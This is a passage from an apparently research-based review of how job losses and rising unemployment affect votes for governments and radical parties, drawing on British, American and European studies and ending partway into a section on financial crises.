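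People who lose their own jobs become less likely to support the governing party. Upward and Wright (2024), in *Income shocks, political support and voting behaviour*, used two linked household surveys that began in 1991 to follow British workers for up to ten years after redundancy or dismissal. They compared them with workers who had not lost a job, weighted so that the two groups had similar pay, work histories and political views beforehand. Losing a job reduced support by 2 to 3 percentage points, from an average of about 32%, for at least the length of an electoral cycle. The estimated fall in actual votes was 2 to 4 points, but the surveys recorded votes less often and most of those estimates could be due to chance. Fringe parties did not gain.

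Support for the government fell about as much among people whose pay fell a lot as among people whose pay fell less. People whose partner lost a job did not turn against the government, even though this cuts household income sharply. Upward and Wright think lost status and self-esteem may matter more than lost income.

This finding is compatible with the county and constituency studies that find no punishment. If 206 people lose their jobs and each becomes 2 to 4 points less likely to vote for the incumbent, the incumbent loses between four and eight votes, too few for any comparison of counties to detect. The same arithmetic makes the American result harder to explain. The average matched layoff affected 431 workers, who would account for at most 17 votes if they reacted as strongly as the British workers did, while the Democratic lead shifts by about 300. Most of that shift must come from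 people who were not laid off, yet in Britain even the partners of those who lost their jobs did not react.

The cause of the job losses may also matter. Hernandez Martinez and colleagues contrast their results with Rickard's (2022) study of Spain, which looked at offshoring, when a firm moves production abroad. Governing parties of both left and right lost more votes in municipalities where firms had offshored jobs than elsewhere, and their losses were larger where more jobs went. One explanation is that voters think the government could have kept the firm in the country, for example by offering a subsidy.

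LSE's *Covid is likely to accelerate offshoring* (2021) reports an online survey of 1,000 people in Spain in October 2018. In it, 54% said that offshoring would make them less likely to vote for the incumbent, and half as many said so about a local firm moving to another part of the country. Stated intentions are weaker evidence than votes, but the comparison is informative because the local jobs disappear in both cases.

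American research on trade is consistent with this. Margalit's study of the 2004 election, which the politics site Good Authority summarised, found that voters reacted much more to local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially through offshoring, than to jobs lost for other reasons. The reaction was weaker where the government had approved more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. The total effect was still small, lowering President Bush's share of the national vote by only about 0.2 points.

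Who loses the jobs can matter too. In *Gone For Good*, Baccini and Weymouth (2019) studied manufacturing layoffs and presidential elections from 2008 to 2016, and found that the vote against the incumbent party rose more when the laid-off workers were white. They argue that white voters saw the loss of factory jobs as a threat to their social status.

The Cleveland study could easily miss reactions like these because it pools layoffs of every cause, including moves abroad, bankruptcies and mergers, and about 70% of its notices come from outside manufacturing. If voters punish governments mainly for jobs that go abroad, the average effect across all layoffs could be close to zero.

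### What a comparison of counties leaves out

Like comparisons of unemployment between counties, the local layoff studies cannot detect a shift that every place shares. Suppose that a wave of layoffs turns voters everywhere against the president's party by $n$ points, because everyone sees the same news, and that voters in places with a layoff turn against it by a further $l$ points. The comparison then gives

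$$(n + l) - n = l$$

and $n$ disappears. If $n$ is 3 and $l$ is zero, the president's party has lost three points across the country and the study reports no effect.

For this reason, the half-point estimate can't be scaled up to the whole country. It measures how far one county moves away from similar counties nearby, and if every county had a layoff at once, there would be no unaffected counties to compare against.

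The financial crisis reached every county in the final weeks of the 2008 presidential campaign. *Presidential Voting and the Local Variability of Economic Hardship*, by Cho and Gimpel, found that rising unemployment, foreclosures and high petrol prices helped the Democrats in areas that were critical to winning the election, but that the effect varied a great deal from place to place. Some of the people hit by the downturn would never have voted Republican, so the party had no votes to lose among them. Comparing places can hide much of the crisis's effect, because it doesn't show how many votes the Republicans lost where local conditions were still good.

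Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can pick up a national shift because they compare each voter with her own earlier views, not with a neighbouring county. Hillygus and Henderson (2010) used such a survey in *Political Issues and the Dynamics of Vote Choice in 2008* and concluded that the economic collapse mattered less to people's choices than commentators often suggested. With this approach, however, it is hard to separate the economy's effect from that of everything else that happened in the same weeks of a campaign.

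The Cleveland estimate also leaves out many of the biggest layoffs, because the researchers could seldom match a very large county with a similar one in the same state that had escaped a sizable layoff. The 195 unmatched events affected an average of 2,958 people each, against 431 in the matched events. They happened in counties that had, on average, more than three times as many workers as the matched counties. The half-point estimate therefore mostly describes small and medium-sized counties, where Republicans had typically been winning by about twenty points of the votes cast. Little is known about how a large city votes after a layoff of several thousand people.

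## Why do people who keep their jobs change their vote?

Early models of economic voting predicted elections from national statistics without explaining how those statistics influence individual voters. The review *Voting and the Macroeconomy* points out that even Gerald Kramer's pioneering 1971 model did not explain how individual voters' decisions add up to a national swing. In *General economic conditions and national elections* (1973), the economist George Stigler saw little reason why moderate ups and downs in the economy should change votes in any consistent way. A moderate downturn puts few voters out of work, so if it does move an election, most of the change must come from people who still have jobs.

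### A swing too large for the unemployed

If American unemployment rose by two points and people stayed out of work for about as long as in 2024, about 7.4 million more people would be unemployed at some time in the year. If each became 2 to 4 points less likely to vote for the government, as the British workers who lost their jobs did, the government would lose 150,000 to 300,000 votes. But a government that loses one point of vote share for each point of unemployment would lose 3 million votes out of 150 million, so the newly unemployed would account for at most a tenth of the loss.

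Arthur Okun, the economist who created the misery index, replied in *Comments on Stigler's Paper* (1973) that there was more to the relationship than Stigler allowed. But even if the rise put twice as many people out of work as in the calculation above, the unemployed alone would account for at most 20% of the lost votes.

There is less to explain if a small rise in unemployment without a recession does not by itself lose a government any votes, which is the low end of the range of estimates. At the high end, one voter in fifty changes sides after a two-point rise.

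Paul McCracken (1973), in *The Practice of Political Economy*, sided with Stigler, citing a 1972 survey. White-collar workers who felt good about their own finances outnumbered those who felt bad by 65 percentage points, but the margin was only 13 points for the country's economy and politics. Among blue-collar workers, the margins were 48 and −1. Most people in both groups also blamed unemployment on a lack of skills rather than a lack of jobs. McCracken concluded that people do not connect their own welfare closely with what the government does, so modest economic swings should seldom decide elections. But the figures also show that people can be content with their own lives and unhappy with the state of the country, and they may vote on the latter.

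### Judging the country's economy

Political scientists call voting based on the national economy sociotropic voting, and voting based on one's own finances pocketbook voting. Donald Kinder and D. Roderick Kiewiet found hardly any pocketbook voting in American congressional elections from 1956 to 1976. Voters who had recently been unemployed were little inclined to punish the incumbent party. But in *Policy-Oriented Voting in Response to Economic Issues* (1981), Kiewiet found that such voters were modestly more likely to vote Democratic in nearly every election. Both results make sense if losing a job moves people towards the party they trust on unemployment, whoever is in office.

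Judgements of the national economy seem to matter more. Becher and Donnelly's *Economic Performance, Individual Evaluations, and the Vote* (2013) analysed 151 surveys from 18 countries and found that voters' views of how the national economy had done accounted for most of the economy's effect on the incumbent's vote.

People who like the government tend to say that the economy is doing well. Alt and Lassen (2013), in *Unemployment Expectations, Information, and Voting*, tried to get round this bias in Denmark, where unemployment had risen from 1.5% in late 2008 to between 4% and 4.5% in 2011. They matched a panel survey of about 6,000 Danes to official records of their incomes and spells of unemployment. They told one randomly chosen group the actual unemployment rate, another about plans to tighten public spending, and a third nothing. Then they asked everyone what the national unemployment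 rate would be in a year.

The information changed people's forecasts, and the forecasts affected whether people voted for the centre-right government, which lost the 2011 election. Alt and Lassen used the random groups mainly to check whether party loyalty was producing the forecasts, and found no sign that it was. They then estimated the size of the forecasts' effect on voting from ordinary, non-experimental comparisons of voters, so that estimate is less secure than a purely experimental result.

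Voters' views of the national economy could let a small rise in unemployment have a large effect, because every voter can form such a view and only one in fifty has to act on it. But voters first have to notice the rise. *Media Influence on Vote Choices* (Garz and Martin, 2020) cites research finding that most Americans' guesses of their own state's unemployment rate are wrong by more than five points. People with so vague an idea of the rate will not notice it go from 4% to 5% unless they see other signs of the change.

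### Learning about the economy from people like oneself

Voters who keep their jobs can learn about the economy from the people around them. *Mecro-Economic Voting* (Ansolabehere, Meredith and Snowberg, 2014) proposes that voters care about the national economy but learn about it mostly from how people similar to themselves are doing. Survey respondents' estimates of the unemployment rate varied with the economic conditions of people like them and were correlated with how they voted. Over time, unemployment in a person's state was also correlated with their view of the national economy and their support for the president. In the Danish results, forecasts of national unemployment likewise depended on unemployment in people's own area and occupation, and on their own fear of losing a job.

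The theory explains how somebody with a secure job can react to layoffs, and why surveys can make her look like a sociotropic voter when she is generalising from her own circle. It does not by itself explain a large reaction to a small rise. Suppose a two-point national rise falls entirely on occupations that employ a tenth of the labour force. Unemployment in those occupations rises by 20 points, and people in them will think the country is in a depression. The other nine-tenths see no change. If people react in proportion to what they see, a tenth of voters react ten times as strongly, and the total reaction is the same as if the rise had been spread evenly. The total is larger only if people overlook a little unemployment around them and react sharply to a lot.

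### A partner's risk

Abou-Chadi and Kurer (2021), in *Economic Risk within the Household and Voting for the Radical Right*, studied how one partner's risk of unemployment affects the other's vote in eleven West European countries. They measured risk by the unemployment rate in a person's occupational group, which averaged 15.2% in elementary jobs such as cleaning and 6.8% in clerical ones. They linked these rates to survey answers from 31,312 working-age people who lived with a partner.

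People in occupations with little unemployment had about a 6% chance of voting for a radical right party, and people in the riskiest occupations had a chance of over 17%. With their own risk held constant, their partner's risk raised the chance from 6% to about 15%. Neither being unemployed nor having an unemployed partner made a significant difference. Upward and Wright had also found that British voters did not turn against the government when a partner lost a job. So the threat of unemployment seems to change votes more than unemployment itself, and in most occupations the great majority of the people under threat still have jobs.

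Abou-Chadi and Kurer found that one partner at high risk of losing their job was enough to make the radical right more attractive to both, and that the effect was largest on a partner whose own job was safe. They had thought a safe job might instead act as a safety net for the couple. They interpret the result as a sign of protest, because a couple that only wanted insurance against a lost wage would worry less when the other wage was secure. Adding people's views on redistribution and immigration to the analysis did not weaken the effect, which also suggests protest.

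These figures compare occupations with almost no unemployment to occupations with about 20%, a gap about ten times as large as a two-point rise. If the estimates also hold for changes over time, a two-point rise in unemployment in both partners' occupations would raise a 6% chance of voting for the radical right to about 7.4%. That is 0.7 points of the vote per point of unemployment, a little less than the one point that Algan and colleagues found for populist parties in European regions.

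Most of the evidence compares different people, so the pattern may partly reflect backgrounds that couples share and that affect both their jobs and their politics. Abou-Chadi and Kurer reran the analysis within occupational classes, so that it relied largely on changes over time, and found a similar pattern. Households can't add much to the political effect of a small rise in unemployment, since they add only one or two voters for each person at risk. Only about 12% of the people in the study were in couples with very unequal risks. Fear across a whole occupation can reach many more people, but by these estimates the effect of a small rise would still be small.

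### What news coverage adds

News can reach voters who know nobody at risk of losing a job. Its effect is hard to measure because newspapers write more about unemployment when it is higher, so a change in votes could come from the coverage or from unemployment itself. Garz and Martin separated the two by relying on how people read numbers: an unemployment rate of 5.0% looks noticeably worse than 4.9%, though the rates are almost the same.

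Kang (2021), in *How Journalists' Preference for Round Numbers Can Influence Elections*, gives the example of two states where unemployment rises by 0.4 points in the same month, from 4.6% to 5.0% in one and from 4.5% to 4.9% in the other. Their economies are in nearly the same condition, but newspapers in the first state will probably write more about unemployment. If the governor there also does worse with voters than the other governor, the extra coverage is a likely reason.

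Garz and Martin used the unemployment rates that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first published for each state, before revisions, because voters would have seen those figures. They counted a "milestone" when the rate crossed a whole number that it had not crossed in the previous six months. They applied the same rule to round numbers of unemployed people, such as 700,000. In a database of local and regional news from 2000 to 2018, a milestone raised the number of stories about unemployment by about 9.5%, from an average of 0.8 a day. In the month of a governor's election, the increase was about eight times as large.

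They then compared the results of 342 elections for governor between 1994 and 2018. The sitting governor was running again in 195 of them. The table shows how the vote changed when the last unemployment report before the election crossed a round number. The comparison holds constant the level of unemployment and its latest monthly change.

| Last report before the election | Number of elections | Sitting governor's vote share | Governing party's vote share |
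|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rose past a round number | 11 | −10.2 to −11.3 points | −2.4 to −3.9 points |
| Unemployment fell to or past a round number | 29 | +3.7 to +5.7 points | +1.4 to +3.1 points |

Only the losses of sitting governors are clearly statistically significant. The gains are at best marginally significant. The effects on the governing party, which include elections where the governor was not running, could all be due to chance. When unemployment did not cross a round number in the last report, its latest monthly change had no relation to the governor's vote.

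A loss of ten points is more than four times what Fair estimated in 1978 for a whole extra point of unemployment, and the states compared here differ by perhaps a tenth of a point. Martin told Kang that the effect was bigger than he and Garz had expected. The estimate depends on very few elections. According to the paper's appendix, bad crossings came before only 11 of the 342 elections (3.2%), and not all 11 had a sitting governor on the ballot. None of the governors who ran again after a bad crossing was a Democrat. In one version, the margin of error runs from about 2.5 to 20 points. When Garz and Martin counted only votes for the two main parties, the loss fell to about 8 points. Statistically significant results from small samples also tend to exaggerate the effect. The direction of the effect is believable, but its true size is probably well below ten points.

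Some of Garz and Martin's checks support the direction of the effect they found. Crossings just after an election had no clear effect on its result, as expected if the method works. Governors' approval ratings fell by 8 to 10 points after a bad crossing in an election month and did not move after crossings at other times, although this evidence comes partly from the same few elections. Garz and Martin could not show directly that news caused the losses. Voters may react to the round numbers themselves rather than to news, and there was limited evidence that campaigns adjusted their advertising. Garz and Martin think news is the better explanation because few voters know the unemployment rate accurately enough to notice a crossing on their own.

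If the effect is real, news that unemployment has reached a new whole number can lose incumbents many votes even when the rise is tiny, but only if it comes in the last report before the election. Reaching a new whole number one or two reports earlier had no clear effect. If unemployment rises from 4% to 6% over two years, it reaches two new whole numbers in 24 monthly reports, so the chance that the last report before a given election is one of them is about one in twelve. Even a ten-point penalty in 3.2% of elections for governor averages out to only about 0.3 points across all of them. News of this kind could decide a close race, but it can't be the usual reason that governments lose votes when unemployment rises.

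Evidence from other countries also limits how much news can explain. *Do Voters Respond to the Economy or to News Reporting* (Kayser and Peress, 2026) analysed 3 million news articles from 15 developed countries and found that about 30% of the effect of economic growth on elections ran through the tone of the news, while the effect of unemployment was direct. This makes sense, because people see neighbours lose their jobs but do not experience a growth rate. The finding does not necessarily contradict Garz and Martin's result, because they measured how much news there was, while Kayser and Peress measured how positive or negative it was. The "direct" effect includes everything that did not pass through the tone of the articles, such as fear at work and conversations at home, as well as personal job loss.

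News coverage has a bias that could make a small rise in unemployment look worse. In an earlier study of newspapers in 16 developed democracies, Kayser and Peress found that the papers covered the economy fairly accurately but gave more space to bad outcomes, according to Hertie School's *How biased are the media really?* Coverage and public opinion also follow changes in the economy more than its condition, according to LSE's *The media and public opinion react to changes in economic conditions*, so a rise from a low level can get more attention than steady high unemployment. Garz and Martin found similar increases in coverage for good and bad crossings, so if bad crossings do hurt governors more than good ones help them, the difference comes mostly from how voters react.

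Garz and Martin's news data end in 2018, and the statistician Andrew Gelman doubts that national figures still influence voters as they used to. He argues in *Update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025) that well-publicised unemployment and inflation rates once gave people a common standard for comparing election years, but that the news media are now too fragmented for this. If he is right, a one-point rise in the national unemployment rate would move fewer votes through the news than before, and votes would depend more on the layoffs people hear about at work and at home.

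## Do radical parties gain when unemployment rises?

In Europe after 2008, radical parties gained more in the regions where unemployment rose further, but most of that evidence comes from a deep crisis. Outside the regions with the steepest rises, the gain per percentage point of unemployment was about half as large and could have been due to chance. Unemployment seems to help the radical left more reliably than the radical right.

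### Which parties gained

The most detailed evidence comes from Algan and colleagues' study of European regions. They sorted non-mainstream parties into four kinds: the radical left, such as Syriza in Greece; the far right, such as the National Front in France; populist parties, which set "the people" against a corrupt elite and may be on the left or the right; and parties that oppose the European Union or want their region to secede. A party can belong to several kinds, and most populist parties are also Eurosceptic.

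The table shows the average vote share of each kind of party before and after the crisis, and how many percentage points that share gained for each extra point of regional unemployment. The ordinary estimates compare each region with its own past, while the instrumented ones use the region's pre-crisis share of construction to predict its unemployment. Each range covers estimates that account for trends shared by many regions in different ways.

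| Kind of party | Share 2000–08 | Share 2009–16 | Gain per point (ordinary) | Gain per point (instrumented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Populist | 17% | 25% | 0.9–1.1 | 2.1–3.6 |
| Eurosceptic or separatist | 20% | 28% | 0.7–1.0 | 1.5–2.6 |
| Radical left | 6% | 8% | 0.5–0.8 | 1.0–2.2 |
| Far right | 11% | 12% | 0.2–0.4 | 0.8–1.8 |
| Any of the four | 25% | 32% | 0.9–1.1 | 2.1–4.4 |

The usually quoted result, a one-point gain in vote share for each one-point rise in unemployment, is for all populist parties combined. The ordinary estimate for the far right alone is less than half as large, and in two of its three versions it could be due to chance.

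These figures leave out radical candidates who run for mainstream parties, so they may understate the change in politics. In a country with two dominant parties, such as the United States, radical politics may grow mainly through such candidates.

### How the construction estimate works

The instrumented estimates rely on regional differences in construction's share of output before the crisis. In 2007, that share ranged from about 2% to 15%.

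The calculation has two steps. First, for each extra point of construction before the crisis, unemployment rose by an extra 0.67 points afterwards. Second, for each extra point of construction, the anti-establishment vote rose by an extra 1.6 points. If construction affected votes only by raising unemployment, then 0.67 points of unemployment produced 1.6 points of votes, and a full point produced

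$$\frac{1.6}{0.67} \approx 2.4$$

These figures allow for different trends in northern, southern, eastern and central Europe. Without that allowance, the first step gives 1.25, the second still gives 1.6, and the estimate falls to about 1.3. The higher figures in the table come from a version that uses every election instead of averages before and after the crisis.

If construction also affected votes in some other way, dividing by 0.67 magnifies the error. Suppose a region with one more point of construction also gained half a point of anti-establishment votes because a collapse in house prices angered its homeowners. The estimate would then be too high by 0.5 / 0.67, or about 0.75 points.

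Algan and colleagues looked for such routes. Construction firms depend on permits and public contracts, so a building boom might increase bribery, which might drive voters to anti-establishment parties. But in a 2004 survey, people in regions with more construction did not report more corruption. Anti-establishment parties also had not been doing better in those regions before the crisis. The check on immigration is weaker. The economists Susan Collins and Francesco Giavazzi, who commented on the paper, pointed out that its migration figures seem to include people moving within a country, so they are a poor measure of immigrants from poorer countries.

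Two things could explain why the instrumented estimates are so much larger than the ordinary ones. First, the official unemployment rate is a noisy measure, especially where many people work off the books, and noise pushes ordinary estimates towards zero. Algan and colleagues raise this concern, among others. Second, the construction share may reflect more than unemployment. The estimate of 2.4 is also less reliable because construction is a fairly weak predictor of unemployment once the model allows trends to differ across the four parts of Europe. For job losses outside a property crash, the ordinary estimate of about one point is the safer guide.

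### What happens where the rise is small

Most of the variation in the European data comes from very large rises. Average unemployment in Spain's regions went from 8% in 2007 to 26% in 2013, and eight regions in Spain and Greece passed 30%. Algan and colleagues tested whether such places drive the result by excluding the regions where unemployment rose most. When they excluded the top 10%, where it rose by more than 8.5 points, the link between unemployment and the anti-establishment vote weakened but was still statistically significant. When they excluded the top 25%, the link fell to about 0.5 points of vote share per point of unemployment and was no longer significant. They concluded that it was the severity of the crisis that fuelled support for these parties.

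That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is not strong. Their figures imply a margin of error from about −0.2 to 1.2 percentage points of vote share for each point of unemployment. That range includes both zero and the one-point effect found in the full set of regions. For a two-point rise in unemployment, the best guess is a gain of one point, but the data are compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about 2.5 points.

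The differences between parts of Europe also suggest that small rises matter less. For the four kinds of party together, the link was strongest in the South, where unemployment doubled. In the East, each percentage point rise in unemployment added about half a point to their vote share. According to a Brookings Institution summary of the study by Algan and colleagues, the North came next, and the link was largely absent in the Centre (Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland). In Germany, unemployment rose briefly and then fell back to its old level.

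If small rises in unemployment had large effects, those effects should have shown up in the Centre, although effects are harder to detect where unemployment rates vary little. The pattern was different for populist parties alone, with a link to unemployment in the Centre and no significant one in the North.

The South differed in more than the size of its rise in unemployment. When the paper was presented, the economist Jay Shambaugh suggested that voters may have run out of mainstream alternatives. By 2014, all the mainstream parties in some countries supported cuts in public spending, so a voter who wanted to punish the government for the cuts had to vote for a party outside the mainstream. Elias Papaioannou, who co-wrote the paper, said he would expect a smaller effect from a mild recession like the American one of the early 2000s.

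Algan and colleagues' analysis of the 2016 Brexit referendum deals with a smaller rise in unemployment. Across 379 British districts, unemployment was on average two percentage points higher in 2008–14 than in 2002–06. In districts where the rise was one point larger, the Leave vote was 4.3 to 5.5 points higher. The *level* of unemployment in 2014 mattered much less.

There are good reasons to doubt an effect that size, which would mean that small rises in unemployment can have enormous political consequences. Because there was only one referendum, the analysis can compare districts with each other but not with their own past. It adjusts for age, population, urbanisation and the share of white residents, but not for education, which the economist N. Gregory Mankiw noted in the discussion had a very strong relationship with the Brexit vote. Becker, Fetzer and Novy compared dozens of local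 characteristics and found that low education, low income and a history of manufacturing were all associated with the Leave vote, while unemployment mattered less. When Algan and colleagues applied the construction instrument to the referendum, each extra percentage point of unemployment appeared to add 12 to 17 points to the Leave vote. That is too large to be believable, and suggests that the estimate reflected other features of places that relied on construction.

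### Trust and turnout

Rising unemployment also reduced trust in politicians and parliaments. Using the European Social Survey, Algan and colleagues estimated that a five-percentage-point rise in regional unemployment lowered trust in the national parliament by 1.5 points on a 0-to-100 scale in ordinary estimates, and by about 3.7 points in an instrumental-variable estimate. If the effect is proportional, a two-percentage-point rise would lower trust by 0.6 to 1.5 points. Average trust across all regions was 45 before the crisis and 42 after it, so even a small rise in unemployment could produce a noticeable part of a fall that size.

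Satisfaction with the way democracy works fell more, by 0.5 to 1.2 points for each one-point rise in unemployment. This does not show a turn against democracy, because the same people were also less satisfied with the economy, the government and their own lives, and Algan and colleagues could not separate these feelings. As a check, they looked at trust in the United Nations, which people had little reason to blame for local job losses. It mostly did not change, so people were not simply losing faith in every distant institution.

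*Crisis of Trust* (Foster and Frieden, 2017) supports the general finding with more than 600,000 survey responses from 2004 to 2015. Economic factors explained much of the differences in trust in government between countries and over time, and people with more education and skills trusted their governments more.

It is less clear whether distrust then leads people to vote for radical parties. Collins and Giavazzi pointed out that the paper analyses trust and votes without testing whether one leads to the other. Unemployment could reduce trust and so push people towards radical parties, or it could affect trust and votes separately.

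Turnout could affect the results too. In ordinary estimates, a five-point rise in unemployment was associated with a 2.5-point fall in turnout, measured as a share of registered voters. The instrumented estimates showed no effect.

If mainstream voters stay at home, radical parties' share of the vote rises even though nobody has changed sides, but this can't explain much of the gain. Suppose 700 of every 1,000 registered voters vote and 175 of them choose radical parties, a share of 25%. If unemployment rises by one point and five mainstream voters stay at home, the radical share becomes 175 out of 695, or 25.2%. Abstention would account for at most about a fifth of a one-point gain, so the rest has to come from people who switch to radical parties or who did not vote before.

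### What 49 studies find about the radical right

Algan and colleagues' results are fairly high for this field. *Contextual-level unemployment and support for radical-right parties* (Sipma and Lubbers, 2020) combined 162 estimates from 49 studies. On average, higher unemployment in a region or country went with more support for the radical right, but the correlation was only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, according to *Economic Insecurity and Populist Radical Right Voting*, Harteveld's review of Sipma's doctoral thesis. Two measures with that correlation share less than 0.2% of their variation.

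Even this may be an overestimate. The positive results came mostly from studies designed to test whether unemployment helps the radical right. Studies that included unemployment for other reasons, usually as one of many background factors, mostly found no such effect. This is a sign of publication bias, in which researchers are more likely to write up, and journals to print, results that fit a theory.

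Sipma and Lubbers found the effect in Western and Eastern Europe but not in Northern Europe, and only after 2008. That fits the idea that radical right parties gain from unemployment mainly in a severe crisis.

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to. The 49 studies concern the radical right, and Algan and colleagues' estimate for the far right is also small. On a scale roughly comparable to a correlation, their ordinary estimates are 0.07 to 0.18 for the far right, compared with 0.31 to 0.39 for populist parties in general. The 49 studies also include both the level of unemployment and its change. If only changes matter, as Algan and colleagues found, including levels would pull the average towards zero. Overall, unemployment appears to have a weak effect on the radical right and a stronger one on anti-establishment parties in general.

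### Left or right?

The effect is weak partly because unemployment can push voters both towards and away from the radical right. Harteveld reports that Sipma compared surveys from 2009 and 2014 and found that people in regions with worse economic conditions cared more about the economy, which made them less likely to support the radical right. Few voters think of the radical right as the best manager of the economy. Unemployment may also make people resent immigrants, which would help the radical right, and the two effects can cancel out.

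The radical left does not have this problem, because jobs and redistribution are its main subjects. In *Beyond the 2008 Great Recession*, Gomez and Ramiro studied how individuals voted in 56 elections in 15 European countries between 1996 and 2016. People were more likely to vote for the radical left when unemployment was higher. Gomez and Ramiro found little sign that this effect depended on who was in power. They had expected it to, because voters angry with a social democratic government might look further left, while those angry with a right-wing one could choose the social democrats. The effect was also about the same for voters of every ideology.

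Gomez and Ramiro argue that small parties that have never governed, and so can hardly claim to manage the economy well, can still own the issue of unemployment if voters see them as more committed to doing something about it. Their data include elections well before the crisis, and they cite earlier work by March and Rommerskirchen, who found that unemployment raised the radical left's share of the vote between 1990 and 2008. A link that existed before the crisis is more relevant to small rises in unemployment than one that appeared only in Greece and Spain. The link is not universal, though, as the radical left lost a good deal of support in the Netherlands and Norway during the crisis years.

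Newer research on populist parties has found a similar pattern. In *Regional unemployment, welfare state and the rise of populism in European Union regions*, Adam and Ftergioti (2025) studied every national election in the EU countries and Britain from 2000 to 2018 and found that regions with higher unemployment gave more support to left-wing populist parties.

A country's history, as well as its policies, can affect which parties gain when unemployment rises. In the formerly communist countries, Algan and colleagues found that rising unemployment reduced the radical left vote, which they attributed to people turning away from communist parties and towards right-wing nationalists. The same loss of jobs can therefore help the left in one country and the right in another, depending on which parties are available and what voters remember of them.

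*Mapping the European Far Right in the 21st Century* (Georgiadou, Rori and Roumanias) covers 1,170 national and European elections in 266 regions between 1999 and 2014. It separates far-right parties with links to historical fascism from the populist radical right, which attacks the establishment but does not want to abolish democracy. Higher unemployment helped both, but economic insecurity mattered most for the parties with fascist links, and cultural concerns such as immigration mattered most for the populist radical right.

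### Benefits and budget cuts

Radical parties seem to gain less from unemployment where the state does more for people who lose their jobs. Adam and Ftergioti found a stronger link between unemployment and left-wing populism in countries with less generous welfare states. Several studies, including Halikiopoulou and Vlandas (2016) on unemployment benefits, suggest that such protection makes a political backlash less likely.

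Baccini and Sattler, in *Austerity, Economic Vulnerability, and Populism*, studied what happens when governments take protection away. They used up to 96 elections in 12 Western European countries between 1991 and 2018. Experts had rated each party on a scale from 0 (not populist) to 10 (strongly populist), and Baccini and Sattler calculated a score for each electoral district:

$$P_d = \sum_p s_{pd}\, q_p$$

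Here $s_{pd}$ is party $p$'s vote share in district $d$, and $q_p$ is the party's rating. The ratings stay fixed, so the score rises only when voters move to more populist parties.

They then compared districts before and after national budget cuts, which hurt some places more than others. Populist parties gained after cuts in districts where many people had few skills or worked in manufacturing, but the cuts had little effect elsewhere. Populists also gained in vulnerable districts when European governments cut budgets in normal times, so the pattern did not depend on economic crises. Votes did not shift before the cuts, which makes it less likely that an earlier trend explains the result.

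The gains went to the radical right and not to the radical left, the reverse of what Adam and Ftergioti found for unemployment. The results may differ because unemployment and budget cuts cause different grievances. Rising unemployment makes people worry about jobs, an issue associated with the left. Budget cuts in a struggling factory region can lead people to think that the government will not help them, and right-wing populists offer to protect native workers from both the cuts and foreign competition. Neither study tested this interpretation.

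Algan and colleagues also found that trust in the European Parliament held up better in countries where social benefits per person grew more. But this comparison involves only a few countries, and the ones that could afford more generous benefits were often those the crisis had hurt least.

This evidence suggests that when unemployment rises slightly, the government's response could matter as much as the rise itself. A government that cuts benefits as unemployment goes up by two points may lose more votes to radical parties than one that protects people through a larger rise. The evidence still mostly compares countries and regions that differ in many other ways, so this is a reasonable guess and not an established result.

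### Economy or culture?

Ronald Inglehart and Pippa Norris argued in 2016 that populism is mainly a reaction by people with traditional views to the spread of progressive values, immigration and cosmopolitanism, rather than a result of economic conditions. Algan and colleagues reply that some of these cultural causes are themselves results of the economy. For example, Inglehart and Norris treated distrust of institutions as a cause of populism, but the regional data show that distrust rose where unemployment did.

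Where unemployment rose, more people believed that immigrants were bad for the economy, but views of immigrants' effect on cultural life hardly changed. Sirus Dehdari's study of layoff notices in Sweden linked both economic distress and immigration to votes for the far right. If people blame immigrants for a shortage of jobs, the economic and cultural explanations for those votes partly overlap. However, the 49 studies had mixed results on whether unemployment helps the radical right more where there are more immigrants.

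Politicians can also turn an economic problem into a cultural one. Catherine De Vries and Hector Solaz have found that governing parties talk more about values and identity when the economy gets worse, to avoid blame for it.

Some evidence favours cultural explanations over economic ones. Collins and Giavazzi presented work by Giavazzi and Giacomo Lemoli on Google searches for Alternative for Germany (AfD), a radical right party, in the 16 German states between 2012 and 2016. Searches rose in states that had to take in more asylum seekers, and the state's unemployment rate made no clear difference. Searches are an indirect measure of support, although they roughly tracked the party's results across states. German unemployment was also low in those years, so this is better evidence of what drives the radical right when jobs are plentiful than of what a rise in unemployment would do.

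Differences by age are also hard to explain by economics alone. The crisis cost young people the most jobs, yet unemployment had little effect on their views of immigrants. It changed older people's views more, and its link with anti-establishment politics was somewhat stronger among them. Algan and colleagues suggest that older people react more strongly to the same economic news because they have more traditional values. This fits evidence from other studies that most voters who react to unemployment have not lost their own jobs.

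The political scientist Yotam Margalit argued in 2019 that economic insecurity explains only a modest part of support for populists. Algan and colleagues' averages help to show why this can be true even if their estimates are right. Unemployment in the average region was about 9% in 2000–08 and 10% in 2009–16, while the populist vote went from 17% to 25%. At one point of votes per point of unemployment, the rise in unemployment accounts for about one of those eight extra points. Even the largest instrumented estimate for populist parties, 3.6, would account for less than half. (The averages are rounded, so these shares are approximate.)

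Populists also gained strongly in Northern Europe, where their gains had no significant link with unemployment. Rising unemployment helps to explain why they did so much better in Andalusia or Athens than in places that escaped the worst of the crisis, but not why they also gained where few people lost their jobs. If the ordinary estimate holds for small rises, a two-point rise in unemployment would add about two points to the populist vote, a quarter of the increase that Europe saw over those years. The estimate that leaves out the hardest-hit regions implies a gain of one point.

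## Do ordinary recessions destabilise politics, or only deep crises?

The European regional estimates come from a single severe crisis. Longer records cover many crises and ordinary recessions, and they are the strongest evidence that small rises in unemployment do little to radicalise politics. Since the Second World War, far-right parties have increased their vote by about a third after financial crises, and by little or nothing after ordinary recessions. But these records can't show whether a small shock has no effect or one too small to detect.

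### Financial crises and ordinary recessions

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) uses results from 827 parliamentary elections in 20 advanced economies between 1870 and 2014. It defines a recession as the period from a peak in output per person to the next low point. It counts a recession as financial if a banking crisis broke out within two years of the peak, and as ordinary otherwise. In a banking crisis, banks suffer runs or losses so heavy that they fail, merge under pressure or need state help.

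They then measured how far the far right's vote share had moved from its level at the peak, one to five years later. In simplified form, they estimated

$$\Delta_h y = a + \theta^F_h F + \theta^N_h N$$

where $\Delta_h y$ is the percentage change in the far-right share $h$ years after the peak and $a$ is the usual change in that country. $F$ is 1 if a financial recession has begun and $N$ is 1 if an ordinary one has, so $\theta^F_h$ and $\theta^N_h$ are the effects of the two kinds. The full version also accounts for growth and inflation around the peak.

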